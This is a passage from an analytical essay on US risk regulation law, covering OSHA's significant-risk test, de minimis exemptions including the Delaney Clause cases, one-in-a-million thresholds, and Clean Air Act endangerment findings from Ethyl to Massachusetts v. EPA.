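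Some of the limits were also too weak. OSHA admitted that its new limit for vinyl bromide would leave a risk of 40 deaths per 1,000 workers, and that its limit for carbon tetrachloride would leave 3.7 per 1,000. It said it lacked the time and resources to study lower limits in a rule of this size, but it did not claim that they were infeasible.

This test was stricter than the Benzene votes alone would suggest. Five justices had been willing to let OSHA regulate some risks it could not quantify. "Quantify or explain" leaves room for that, but the opinion also requires OSHA to at least estimate the actual risk. The remedy was even harsher, because the court struck down all 428 limits when companies and unions had challenged only 23. Seminario, an official at the AFL-CIO, the union federation that had sued for stronger protection, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning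 was "not incorrect" but the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She thought the unchallenged limits should have stayed in force. According to NOAA's *Introduction to Occupational Health*, OSHA returned to enforcing the older limits in March 1993. Most of these date from 1971, when OSHA adopted them largely from a list the hygienists' association had published in 1968.

Courts can also strike down a rule when the agency has quantified the risk. In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation pumped into house walls, because it released formaldehyde gas. The commission's statute required substantial evidence of an "unreasonable risk of injury". In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit struck down the ban. The commission had based its cancer risk estimate mainly on a single rat experiment and on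 air measurements in houses whose residents had often complained about the foam. The judges thought the data could not support such a precise estimate. Justice Marshall had warned in 1980 that demanding numbers would encourage agencies to present arbitrary assumptions as science, and *Gulf South* shows that courts may reject the resulting estimates.

### Silica and the value of a detailed record

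OSHA's rule on silica, a dust that workers breathe when they cut or crush rock and concrete, is an example of a successful significant-risk finding. More than two million American workers are exposed to silica. In 2016 OSHA lowered the limit to 50 µg/m³, from 100 in most industries and 250 in construction. It estimated that 11 in 1,000 workers exposed to 100 µg/m³ for 45 years would die of silicosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs, compared with 7 in 1,000 at the new limit. For all lung diseases other than cancer, including silicosis, it estimated 85 deaths per 1,000 workers at 100 µg/m³ and 44 at the new limit. OSHA expected the rule to prevent 642 deaths a year.

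Industry groups attacked OSHA's assumption that silica has no safe level. OSHA had made a similar assumption about benzene in 1978 and lost in court. This time it argued that any safe level was probably below 50 µg/m³, without claiming to have proved that none existed, and cited studies that found a risk of lung cancer at 36 and even 10 µg/m³. It also used the assumption to calculate how large the risk was, as Stevens had said it should.

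The companies also argued that breathing a lot of silica at once might be worse than breathing the same total amount slowly, so OSHA's method could exaggerate the risk at low concentrations. OSHA answered that in the studies supporting this, the effect appeared mostly at 500 µg/m³ or more. The companies also objected that one of OSHA's main studies had smoking histories for only half the workers. OSHA acknowledged the gap but explained why it still considered the study reliable.

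The D.C. Circuit accepted these explanations in 2017. It said that judges should not decide which side of a scientific dispute is "right" if the agency has made a reasonable choice and explained it. OSHA had found a significant risk of four kinds of harm, and the industry conceded that it had to defeat all four findings to win. The judges upheld three and did not need to decide the fourth, which concerned kidney disease. They sent back only one issue, raised by the unions, because OSHA had not adequately explained why it left out protections for workers whose doctors advise them to stop working around silica.

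This case differed from the one in 1992 mainly in how much work OSHA had done on each substance. But OSHA began developing the silica rule in 1997, so it took almost two decades to publish the finding that the court upheld.

### The "grave danger" test

In principle, OSHA can act faster by issuing an emergency standard, which the Act allows when workers face "grave danger". An emergency standard takes effect immediately, and OSHA must begin the ordinary process for a permanent one, which the Act requires it to complete within six months.

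The "grave danger" required for an emergency standard is a higher threshold than significant risk, and OSHA has rarely tried to meet it. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, found that OSHA had issued no emergency standard since 1983 because it had trouble assembling the evidence. OSHA relied instead on inspections, education and the Act's general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards.

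In November 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, OSHA issued an emergency standard for employers with at least 100 workers, covering about 84 million people. Employers had to ensure that workers either were vaccinated or took a weekly test and wore a mask. In January 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to block the rule. The majority thought OSHA probably lacked the authority to issue it, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers workplace hazards and people can catch COVID-19 at home, at school and almost anywhere else. The majority left room for narrower rules where a job creates a special danger, such as research with the virus. OSHA withdrew the standard later that month.

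The majority did not decide whether COVID-19 posed a grave danger. The three dissenting justices thought it plainly did, and they argued that the Act did not exclude a workplace hazard just because it also exists elsewhere. An agency can therefore have strong evidence of a large and urgent risk and still lose in court because the hazard is not the kind its statute covers.

### How much of the delay did the test cause?

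GAO examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed from 1981 to 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, with an average of 93 months (almost eight years). The quickest on GAO's list was the 1989 rule on 428 substances, which the Eleventh Circuit later struck down. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, when OSHA completed only 10 standards.

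Critics of the significant-risk test can point to OSHA's own account. The agency wrote in its 2014 notice that since 1992 it had taken a cautious approach to its "judicially imposed analytical burdens", and that this approach used so many resources that it could not easily prioritize the most dangerous chemicals. Several people GAO interviewed also described a fear of setting standards after losing in court.

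But the test was probably not the main cause of the delays. OSHA finished several chemical rules fairly quickly in the 1980s, when the test already applied. Ethylene oxide took 2.4 years, formaldehyde 3.4 and benzene 4.2. Rules it finished later took much longer. Butadiene, for example, took 12.8 years and hexavalent chromium 12.6. Safety standards, which cover hazards such as scaffolds and machinery, took 102 months on average, compared with 76 for health standards, even though they rarely need a dose-response curve.

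GAO notes that Congress or the courts set deadlines for more of the health standards, which may explain part of this gap. Deadlines probably explain little of it, though. If rules with deadlines took the same average time in both groups, leaving them out would reduce the gap only from 26 months to about 23.

OSHA can be slow to regulate a hazard even when there is little scientific doubt about it, as with combustible dust explosions. Professor Silverstein told the Senate HELP Committee that federal investigators had urged OSHA to write a rule after dust explosions killed workers in several factories. Two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. Nearly six years after the investigators' warning, OSHA still had no rule.

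Feasibility analysis seems to have been a heavier burden than the risk finding. Courts have required OSHA to show that many of its standards are technically and economically feasible in each affected industry. OSHA staff gather the evidence by visiting workplaces, usually with the employer's permission, and sometimes by surveying whole industries. Officials told GAO that designing a survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. In the 1990s OSHA picked seven chemicals from a list of 60 candidates and completed risk assessments for them, but it never proposed new limits. Exposures to some had already fallen or companies had adopted controls voluntarily, while others would have required substantial resources to study the technology and costs.

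White House review adds more time. At a Senate hearing in 2012, Randy Rabinowitz, who worked for a group that monitors the White House budget office, said the office's review of an OSHA rule could take from a few months to a few years, as Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports. Since 1996 OSHA has also had to consult a panel of small businesses before proposing some rules, which takes several months. Changing political priorities also interrupt the work. Center for Progressive Reform's *Why OSHA Can't Regulate* blames three decades of attacks by business groups, conservative think tanks and members of Congress. But Revae Moran, a GAO director, told the senators that her staff could not always tell why OSHA took so long, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*.

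GAO's averages are seriously limited as evidence on this question because they include only standards OSHA finished. They would omit any rule that the significant-risk test caused OSHA to abandon or never start. The strongest evidence against the test is probably the hundreds of exposure limits that OSHA has not updated since 1971, although the Eleventh Circuit rejected OSHA's feasibility findings as well as its risk findings in 1992.

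The test's defenders see a benefit in all this work. A paper from the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), which favors limits on agency power, calls Benzene a "landmark victory" for quantitative risk assessment and says OSHA fervently resisted the requirement. This view has some merit, since the 1987 benzene rule rested on far better evidence than the 1978 one. But OSHA could have gained much of that benefit without spending most of a decade on each rule.

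Deadlines appear to speed up rulemaking. The nine standards for which Congress or a court set a timetable took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. Some of that difference may be because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment. Even if an agency finished a rule about an AI model in 55 months, the developer might have replaced the model several times by then.

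## When may an agency ignore a risk as too small?

An agency may usually ignore a risk if regulating it would achieve almost nothing, unless the statute is too strict to allow exceptions. Judges call this the de minimis doctrine, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Chief Justice Burger mentioned in the Benzene case that OSHA could ignore such risks, but the D.C. Circuit did much more to define when an agency may do so.

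### The 50-ton exemption

The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Alabama Power Company v. Costle* (1980, though later courts usually cite it as 1979). In 1977 Congress had amended the Clean Air Act to protect areas where the air was still fairly clean. Anyone who wanted to build a large industrial facility in such an area needed a permit first. The builder had to use the best available pollution controls and show that the new emissions would not raise local pollution by more than a set amount.

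EPA exempted facilities that would emit less than 50 tons of any pollutant a year with their controls running. It estimated that without this exemption, permit officials would have to review about 2,400 more applications, at a cost far greater than the benefit of a "relatively insignificant" cut in emissions. The Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund objected that the Act contained no such exemption. EPA admitted that it had expanded an exemption Congress had written only for additions to existing plants.

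Judge Leventhal held that EPA had exceeded its authority. The exemption no longer mattered much in practice, because another part of the ruling limited the permit program to facilities emitting at least 100 tons a year after controls. But EPA might try to rewrite it, so he explained that the agency could exempt a category of cases when "the burdens of regulation yield a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress had been "extraordinarily rigid". He thought most regulatory statutes allow this. The agency has to prove that the matter is trivial.

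An agency cannot use the de minimis doctrine just because it thinks a rule's costs exceed its benefits. Suppose a rule would prevent five deaths a year and cost $1 billion. Five deaths are too many to count as de minimis, so the agency could decline to act only if its statute let it weigh costs against benefits, even though many economists would say the rule costs too much. EPA had defended the 50-ton exemption by comparing costs and benefits in this way.

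### When an agency cannot do everything

Leventhal also described an exemption for "administrative necessity", which applies when an agency lacks the money, time or staff to do what Congress ordered. Because this exemption depends on the agency's capacity rather than the size of the risk, it could in principle excuse an agency from regulating a serious risk. An agency with plenty of staff can still use a de minimis exemption if the risk is small enough.

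Courts are very reluctant to accept a claim of necessity, especially when the agency predicts that a task will be too hard without having tried it. In an earlier case, EPA said it could not process millions of water pollution permits for sources such as farm and storm runoff. The court answered that EPA could write general permits, each covering many sources.

The largest claim of this kind concerned greenhouse gases. Williams (2016), in *Administrative Necessity*, quotes an estimate that the Clean Air Act's ordinary permit rules would have covered more than six million additional sources. The permit programs' annual cost would have risen from $74 million to $22.5 billion, and they would have needed another 200,000 employees. EPA responded with a "Tailoring Rule" that departed from the text of the Act. It argued that an agency may adjust a requirement if the task is still impossible after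 the agency has streamlined the work as far as the statute allows. Williams replied that EPA had assembled this test from scattered remarks in a handful of opinions. He found no case in which a court had used necessity to uphold an exception that contradicted a statute.

### Two dyes and the Delaney Clause

The de minimis doctrine was hardest to apply in food and drug law. In 1958 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Congress passed similar bans for color additives in 1960 and animal drug residues in 1968 (Merrill, *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, 1988). All three bans are known as the Delaney Clause, after the congressman who proposed the first.

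The ban became harder to tolerate as science advanced. Scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 they had identified 37, along with more than 500 substances that cause cancer in animals. Chemists could also detect much smaller traces of these substances in food. Merrill, who had been FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, wrote that such changes gave officials "irresistible incentives" to reinterpret the clause or ignore it.

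In August 1986 FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the skin, although it agreed that both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated that users' lifetime cancer risk was at most one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and claimed an inherent power to disregard them. It said that any lifetime risk below one in a million would generally qualify as trivial.

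In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Judge Williams agreed that the risks were trivial. He noted that eating one peanut every 250 days, with the amount of natural mold toxin FDA permits, would give a person a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of liver cancer. Spending 17 hours a year in Denver instead of Washington would give a person an equal risk of cancer, because Denver's altitude exposes people to more cosmic radiation. The risk from the red dye was one-ninth as large.

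The judges still ruled against FDA, "with some reluctance". Under the clause, once FDA finds that a color additive causes cancer in animals, the additive "shall be deemed unsafe". In the neighboring provision on other hazards, Congress had told FDA to weigh several factors, including how much of the substance people would encounter, but it had given no such instruction for carcinogens.

The clause's legislative history supported the same conclusion. In 1960, some scientists asked Congress to let FDA approve minute amounts of a carcinogen if experts thought them probably harmless. The House committee rejected the idea, relying on testimony from Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose. Flemming also promised to come back to Congress if that changed.

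After the lawsuit began, FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a substance could cause tumors in rats without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. Williams saw this as the same de minimis exception in different words.

Judge Williams could see why Congress might have wanted an absolute ban on carcinogenic dyes. Cancer frightened people, and several members thought the public could easily do without a few shades of lipstick. But he also pointed out that the ban could make consumers less safe, which nobody seems to have told Congress. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million could switch to a dye that is toxic in some other way and carries a risk of one in 10 million.

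The case also shows that a de minimis exemption may not save an agency any work. FDA had to complete the animal tests and then obtain a risk assessment before it could call the risks trivial.

FDA kept some flexibility in deciding which substances the clause covers. In a 1979 case about a chemical that passes from plastic bottles into drinks, the D.C. Circuit said that FDA could treat a negligible amount as outside the legal definition of a food additive. FDA later turned this idea into a general rule for traces of packaging chemicals, called the "threshold of regulation". In 1984 another appeals court let FDA approve a green dye that contained a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in tests.

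### Pesticides on raisins

*Public Citizen* concerned only color additives, and the judges said that food additives might be different. EPA, which regulates pesticide residues in food, tested that possibility. In 1988 it classified several pesticides as carcinogens but kept its rules allowing them in processed foods, on the ground that the risk was de minimis. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the rules for four of these pesticides, including benomyl, which EPA allowed on raisins and tomato products.

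The law treated raw and processed foods differently. EPA could permit some carcinogenic residue on raw food, and the same residue could lawfully remain after canning or drying if its concentration did not exceed the limit for the raw food. If processing left a higher concentration, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. A 1987 study by the National Academy of Sciences suggested that this distinction had little to do with the risk of cancer. The law could allow a more dangerous pesticide and ban a less dangerous one because only the latter became concentrated during processing.

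EPA argued that a de minimis exception would make the system more sensible, and that Congress had not been thinking about pesticides when it wrote the clause. Judge Schroeder rejected both arguments. Congress had written the clause because FDA allowed small amounts of a pesticide called Aramite in food despite knowing that it caused cancer. She wrote that revising the system was a job for Congress.

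The Supreme Court let the decision stand. EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might now be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who headed EPA when the Ninth Circuit ruled, had warned that more harmful pesticides could replace some of them.

The Food Quality Protection Act of August 1996 removed pesticide residues on food from the Delaney Clause and created a new standard for them, as Cross explains in *The Consequences of Consensus*. The Act came four years after *Les* and almost nine years after Williams suggested that the time for Congress to step in "may well have arrived".

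Congress left the clause in place for color additives, and in January 2025 FDA (2025) applied it to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food and swallowed drugs "as a matter of law". The dye causes cancer in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that does not occur in humans. FDA was already studying that mechanism when *Public Citizen* reached the court in 1987. *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that food companies have until January 2027 to stop using the dye and that some other countries still allow it.

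### One in a million

Agencies seem to have chosen the one-in-a-million figure themselves. Ricci, Cox and Baram (1987), in *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment*, found that the statutes gave no guidance on how small a risk must be before an agency can disregard it. A footnote in *Public Citizen* lists several early uses of the figure. FDA relied on it in a 1982 decision about another dye, Green No. 6, to which the Delaney Clause did not apply. EPA used it in general guidelines in 1984 and in a hazardous waste proposal in 1986. GAO later reported that EPA also generally defined a "negligible" pesticide risk as an added lifetime risk of one in a million or less. The D.C. Circuit expressly declined to say whether one in a million was the right threshold.

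Agencies usually compare the threshold with a deliberately high estimate of the risk. The true risk may be much lower, or zero, so the threshold is stricter in this respect than it sounds.

But it is also a measure of individual risk, and a small individual risk can add up across a large population. If all 340 million people in the United States used Red No. 19 as the panel assumed, the worst-case estimate would imply about 38 cancers over their lifetimes. For Orange No. 17, it would imply about 0.02, so probably nobody would get cancer from it. Both dyes easily passed FDA's test, though the first figure might trouble some people. Ricci and colleagues argued that agencies should consider individual and population risk together when they set a cutoff.

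A general cutoff can also fail politically. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, adopted a policy that treated some low radiation doses as "below regulatory concern". The policy met strong public opposition, and Congress revoked it.

### Vinyl chloride and the meaning of "safe"

EPA has used one in a million differently in regulating toxic air pollutants. The Clean Air Act required EPA to set limits that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For vinyl chloride, a carcinogen with no known safe level, EPA required the lowest emissions that the best available technology could achieve. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that EPA had to ban emissions altogether because no level was known to be safe.

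The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in 1987 in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. EPA had calculated that applying NRDC's reading to all such pollutants would end coal-fired power, steelmaking and oil refining, among other things. The judges could not believe Congress had intended this without anyone mentioning it. They also relied on the Benzene decision's statement that "safe" does not mean free of risk.

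EPA's approach had the opposite problem, because it allowed the agency to approve almost any level of danger. A judge asked EPA's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer said EPA could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and a lower limit would cost far too much.

The judges therefore told EPA to proceed in two steps. It must first decide, without considering cost or technology, what level of risk is "safe", or acceptable "in the world in which we live". It then sets the actual limit, which can be lower than that level to provide the ample margin. It may consider cost and feasibility in this second step.

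They thought a margin was especially important when EPA estimates risks at low exposures by drawing a straight line down from high ones. Such a line gives a risk for any exposure above zero, even where nobody has evidence of harm. For the same reason, any claim that a risk is exactly one in a million is somewhat doubtful.

EPA applied the two steps to benzene in 1989, after asking the public about four ways to define acceptable risk. One was to judge each case on all the evidence. The others were fixed limits: one cancer case a year nationwide, a 1-in-10,000 risk for the most exposed person, or a one-in-a-million risk for that person. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) combined elements of all four.

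At the first step, EPA would normally accept a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person. It calculated this risk for someone who breathes the highest modeled concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. The limit was not a "rigid line", so EPA could reject a lower risk if many people were exposed. It would also give more weight to a risk estimate for a proven human carcinogen than to the same estimate for a substance tested only in animals. At the second step, EPA would try to limit the risk to 1 in 1 million or less for as many people as possible.

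One in a million was therefore a goal here, and EPA could decide not to pursue it. Vents at plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, two industrial chemicals, posed a cancer risk of 2 in 100,000 to the most exposed person, or 20 times the goal. EPA required no new controls. State rules had already cut emissions by at least 98%, and EPA expected the remaining emissions to cause about one cancer every 300 years nationwide. Further controls would have cost about $200,000 a year, or about $60 million for each cancer avoided even if they had removed the entire risk.

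For benzene storage tanks, EPA estimated that the most exposed person faced a risk of between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000. It required better controls and then accepted a remaining risk of 3 in 100,000, which was higher than the risk from the vents it had left unregulated. EPA could weigh costs because the court had read the statute to allow it at the second step, but it could not have done so under the de minimis doctrine.

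EPA continued to use the two-step approach after the benzene rule. In a proposal for organic chemical plants, EPA (2006) explained that the Clean Air Act directs it to assess the risk that remains after its technology-based standards take effect. It must add stricter standards if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety.

### Between trivial and significant

An agency has to justify a de minimis exception. A hazard can be too large to qualify for one and still too small to meet the significant-risk condition for the agency to act at all.

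The risk from the vents, 2 in 100,000, is well above one in a million, so an agency could not use that cutoff to call it trivial. If the statute told the agency to regulate every such hazard, it would have to act. But the risk is only one-fiftieth of the 1 in 1,000 that OSHA treats as clearly significant for workers. OSHA could still try to regulate it, since it once suggested that about six in a million might be enough, but it would have to persuade a court without relying on its usual benchmark.

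Travis (1988) proposed setting acceptable risk with a "de manifestis" level, above which a risk is obviously too large to tolerate, and making that level depend on how many people are exposed. This would make it clearer when an agency must act, but officials would still have to use judgment about risks between that level and the trivial ones.

Poor evidence can put a hazard in the same position whatever its true size. Suppose the best available studies place a risk between one in ten million and one in 500. An agency with a duty to regulate could not honestly call the risk trivial, so it would have to regulate. OSHA would have to wait for better studies, unless it could defend assumptions that put the risk near the top of the range.

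## When may regulators act before harm is proved?

A regulator may act before anyone has proved harm if its statute aims to prevent danger and the regulator has a rational basis for expecting that danger. Two federal appeals courts established this in the mid-1970s, in cases about drinking water and leaded gasoline. Congress wrote the courts' approach into the Clean Air Act in 1977, creating the present form of the endangerment finding. EPA used such a finding to regulate greenhouse gases from 2009 until February 2026, when it decided that it had never had that authority.

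### Asbestos-like fibers in Lake Superior

The Reserve Mining Company flushed waste from its iron ore plant into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth, Minnesota. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos. Inhaled asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether swallowing the fibers would too, according to an EBSCO reference article. Many residents pointed out that they had drunk the water for more than thirty years without getting sick.

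In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the federal government, three states and several environmental groups sought to stop a mining company from dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibers into Lake Superior. Federal law covered water pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons", and the Eighth Circuit unanimously read "endangering" to include potential harm. The court had only an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that the fibers might cause cancer, but this gave rise to a "reasonable medical concern", and the court considered the threat grave enough to require a remedy.

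The uncertainty still affected the court's order. The plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore, and the danger was neither "imminent" nor "certain", as Resources' *Compromise on taconite* recounts. The judges therefore gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping in the lake and move its waste to a site on land, rather than shutting the plant down at once.

The precaution may have been unnecessary. EBSCO reports that studies of Duluth's population did not confirm any serious threat from the water, though they could not settle the matter quickly because cancers caused by asbestos often take decades to appear. A court that acts on unproved threats will sometimes restrict a harmless activity, and in this case the slower remedy limited the harm a possible mistake could do.

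### The evidence on leaded gasoline

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in 1923 because it allowed more efficient engines. In 1970 Congress authorized EPA to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". EPA began work on lead in January 1971 and published two proposals. In October 1973, after the Natural Resources Defense Council sued, a court gave the agency 30 days to decide. EPA then ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. It had found that exhaust from leaded gasoline posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children.

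Oil refiners and manufacturers of lead additives challenged the rule, disputing how much of the lead in people's bodies came from the air. They did not dispute that lead is toxic at high concentrations or that cars emitted about 90% of the lead in the air. But most people took in more lead from food, and some children ate chips of old paint. Lead in the blood has the same effects whatever its source, so EPA could not isolate the harm that cars caused.

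EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level. Clinical symptoms usually appeared only at 80 or more, and EPA agreed that 40 was not a sharp line between health and disease. Earlier research suggested that a person who absorbed 60 micrograms a day would eventually reach the warning level. An average adult already absorbed 20 to 30 a day from food. EPA then looked for evidence that lead in the air added substantially to this, and the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) reviews the main studies in detail:

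| Study | What researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Cities | Compared lead in air and blood in seven US cities | No significant correlation between cities, but within each metropolitan area, urban residents had more lead in their blood than suburban ones |
| Daines | Tested women living at different distances from a highway | 23.1 micrograms per 100 grams of blood at 3.7 meters, and about 17.5 at 38 and 122 meters |
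| Albany chamber | Had prisoners who volunteered breathe air with a high lead content for 18 weeks | Average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37, with no significant change in a control group |
| Lead isotopes | Fed one man traceable lead to separate food from air as a source | 28% of the lead in his blood came from air like that of major cities |

Each study had weaknesses. Daines found no difference in a second neighborhood, but the closest women there lived 33.5 meters from the road, where most of the lead had already dispersed. The prisoners breathed about twice as much lead as people in the most polluted cities, and their average blood lead still did not reach the warning level. Judge Wright replied that the companies were in effect complaining that the researchers had stopped before poisoning anyone. The isotope study had results from only one man and preliminary results from a second.

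A three-judge panel struck down the rule in December 1974. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule, five to four.

### Probability and severity

The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright, who wrote for the majority, thought this contradicted the ordinary meaning of "endanger", since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He also explained why proof might come too late. People had breathed lead at then-current levels for only 15 to 20 years, while the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Because everyone breathed some lead, researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically test harmful doses on volunteers.

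Ethyl Corporation, one of the manufacturers, argued as a fallback that harm must at least be "probable". Wright rejected any fixed probability threshold. He wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger the public as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm. He described the probability needed to justify regulation as "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided".

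In its simplest form, this means multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. If a 10% chance of poisoning 1,000 people is just enough to justify a rule, so is a 1% chance of poisoning 10,000. Wright did not say how large the product has to be. He also did not need to decide how far the principle extends to very unlikely disasters, because EPA had found a "significant" risk of lead poisoning, which he considered much more certain than the risk in *Reserve Mining*.

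Ethyl also argued that lead from cars had to be dangerous "in and of itself". Wright showed why this requirement would make regulation impossible. If air and food each gave a person 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, neither would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. He compared isolating the effect of car exhaust to isolating the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose. EPA could therefore consider people's total lead intake and restrict the source it could most easily reduce.

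The agency still could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". It could rely on trends, preliminary data and relationships that scientists suspected but had not fully confirmed, provided it explained its reasoning and the conclusion was rational.

EPA's phrase "significant risk of harm" resembles the test in the Benzene decision four years later, and neither test requires harm itself to be probable. The main difference is that the courts required substantial evidence from OSHA but let EPA make a policy judgment about inconclusive studies if that judgment was rational.

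### The dissenters' case for facts

Judge Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority had given EPA permission to speculate. He saw no real distinction between risks and facts, noting that professional gamblers assess risks by studying facts. In his view, the best evidence about future harm from lead would come from its effects on people during 50 years of use or from laboratory experiments.

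Wilkey accepted that EPA could take other sources of lead into account. But he thought the agency had to show that cars added a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies and that this added amount caused a significant health hazard. He compared EPA's reasoning to a chain from the gas tank to the bloodstream and thought several links were missing. He also accused EPA of dismissing unfavorable studies for flaws that its preferred studies shared.

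Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) defends EPA's choice of studies. When people take in lead from many sources, differences in diet can easily hide the effect of airborne lead, so a study that finds no effect is more likely to be wrong than one that finds an effect. This is a fair reason to give positive studies more weight, although an agency that applied it carelessly could dismiss almost any result it disliked.

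According to the journal, Wilkey also misread the statute, which required EPA to "consider" the medical and scientific evidence but not to decide on that evidence alone. The House had passed a bill requiring "specific findings" from the evidence, but Congress removed those words before the bill became law.

Wilkey's test is workable for a product with a long record, such as leaded gasoline. For a new product, it could prevent EPA from acting until people had been hurt. His procedural objection was stronger. EPA relied on several new studies without telling the public which ones it would use. An earlier version of the rule had drawn comments from at least 218 people and organizations, but Wilkey found only one substantive critique of the final health document. Outside criticism is especially valuable when the evidence is thin, because it may be the only check on an agency's assumptions before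 a rule takes effect.

Judge MacKinnon, the fourth dissenter, agreed that the statute was strongly precautionary but wanted "some showing of an actual danger now or in the future" with a demonstrable basis in fact. He objected to Wright's remark that regulators must sometimes act on a "slight or nonexistent data base", and he thought EPA might well have been able to justify the same rule if the court had sent it back.

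Even the judges who upheld the rule disagreed about how courts should review such decisions. Chief Judge Bazelon thought "technically illiterate judges" should focus on whether the agency's procedure was fair and open. Judge Leventhal answered that judges have to learn enough of the science to tell whether an agency is being irrational. Courts later largely took Leventhal's approach when they reviewed OSHA's rules.

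### The wording Congress chose in 1977

The Clean Air Act of 1970 had used different thresholds for different programs, and the D.C. Circuit compared three of them in *Ethyl*:

| Section | What it covered | Threshold in 1970 | The court's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | Widespread air pollutants | "has an adverse effect" | Actual harm |
| 202 | Emissions from new vehicles | "endangers" | Danger |
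| 211 | Fuels and additives | "will endanger" | Danger |

In 1977 Congress gave all three sections nearly the same wording, and a House committee explained that it meant to support the majority's view in *Ethyl*. The change mattered most for section 108, because EPA no longer had to wait for actual harm. In each phrase of the new wording, Congress also answered a question that had come up in *Ethyl*.

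The head of EPA makes the decision "in his judgment". Wilkey had noticed that this phrase appeared in sections 108 and 202 but not in section 211, and he inferred from its absence that Congress wanted a purely factual decision about fuels. Congress later added the phrase to section 211.

Under section 202, emissions only have to "cause, or contribute to" the pollution, so a source can be regulated even if it would be harmless alone, as Wright had held. Section 202 sets no minimum size for the contribution, whereas the section on factories and power plants requires a category of sources to contribute "significantly".

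Under the current section 202 of the Clean Air Act, EPA must find that the pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public. The old version let EPA act when a car's emissions were only "likely" to contribute to air pollution, but the agency still had to determine that the pollution was dangerous. The new wording lets EPA predict the danger itself. Since danger is already only a possibility of harm, EPA can act on a reasonable prediction that harm is possible, without proof of injury.

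The danger can be to "public health or welfare". The Act defines effects on welfare to include damage to crops and property and effects on weather and climate. The reference to climate had little practical importance until the 2000s.

### From a finding to a duty

Once EPA has found danger, section 211 allows it to restrict a fuel, while section 202 requires it to set emission standards for vehicles. This requirement gives an agency that doesn't want to regulate a reason to avoid making the finding.

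The Environmental Law Reporter notes that in March 1976 a federal court in New York ruled that EPA had to list lead under section 108 because the agency had determined that lead in the air harmed health. Listing a pollutant required EPA to set national air quality standards for it within a year, and the states then had to meet them on a fixed timetable.

Greenhouse gases raised the same problem on a much larger scale. In 1999 a group of organizations petitioned EPA to regulate emissions of these gases from new vehicles, and EPA refused in 2003. It said the Clean Air Act did not cover climate change and that regulation would be unwise even if it did, partly because it might interfere with the president's negotiations with other countries.

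The Supreme Court ruled against EPA by five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice Stevens, who had also written the plurality opinion in the Benzene case, wrote for the majority that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. Under the words "in his judgment", EPA could decide whether the gases contribute to dangerous pollution, but it could not refuse to decide because it preferred a different policy. It could decline because of scientific uncertainty only if the uncertainty was so profound that it could not form a reasoned judgment, and it had to say so.

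Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, pointed out that the Act does not require EPA to make a judgment whenever somebody asks for one, and he thought the agency could reasonably put it off. His reading would leave the timing to each administration, so a president who opposed regulation could postpone the question indefinitely. Under the majority's reading, an agency has to take a position on the evidence and defend it in court, although it can still take years to do so.

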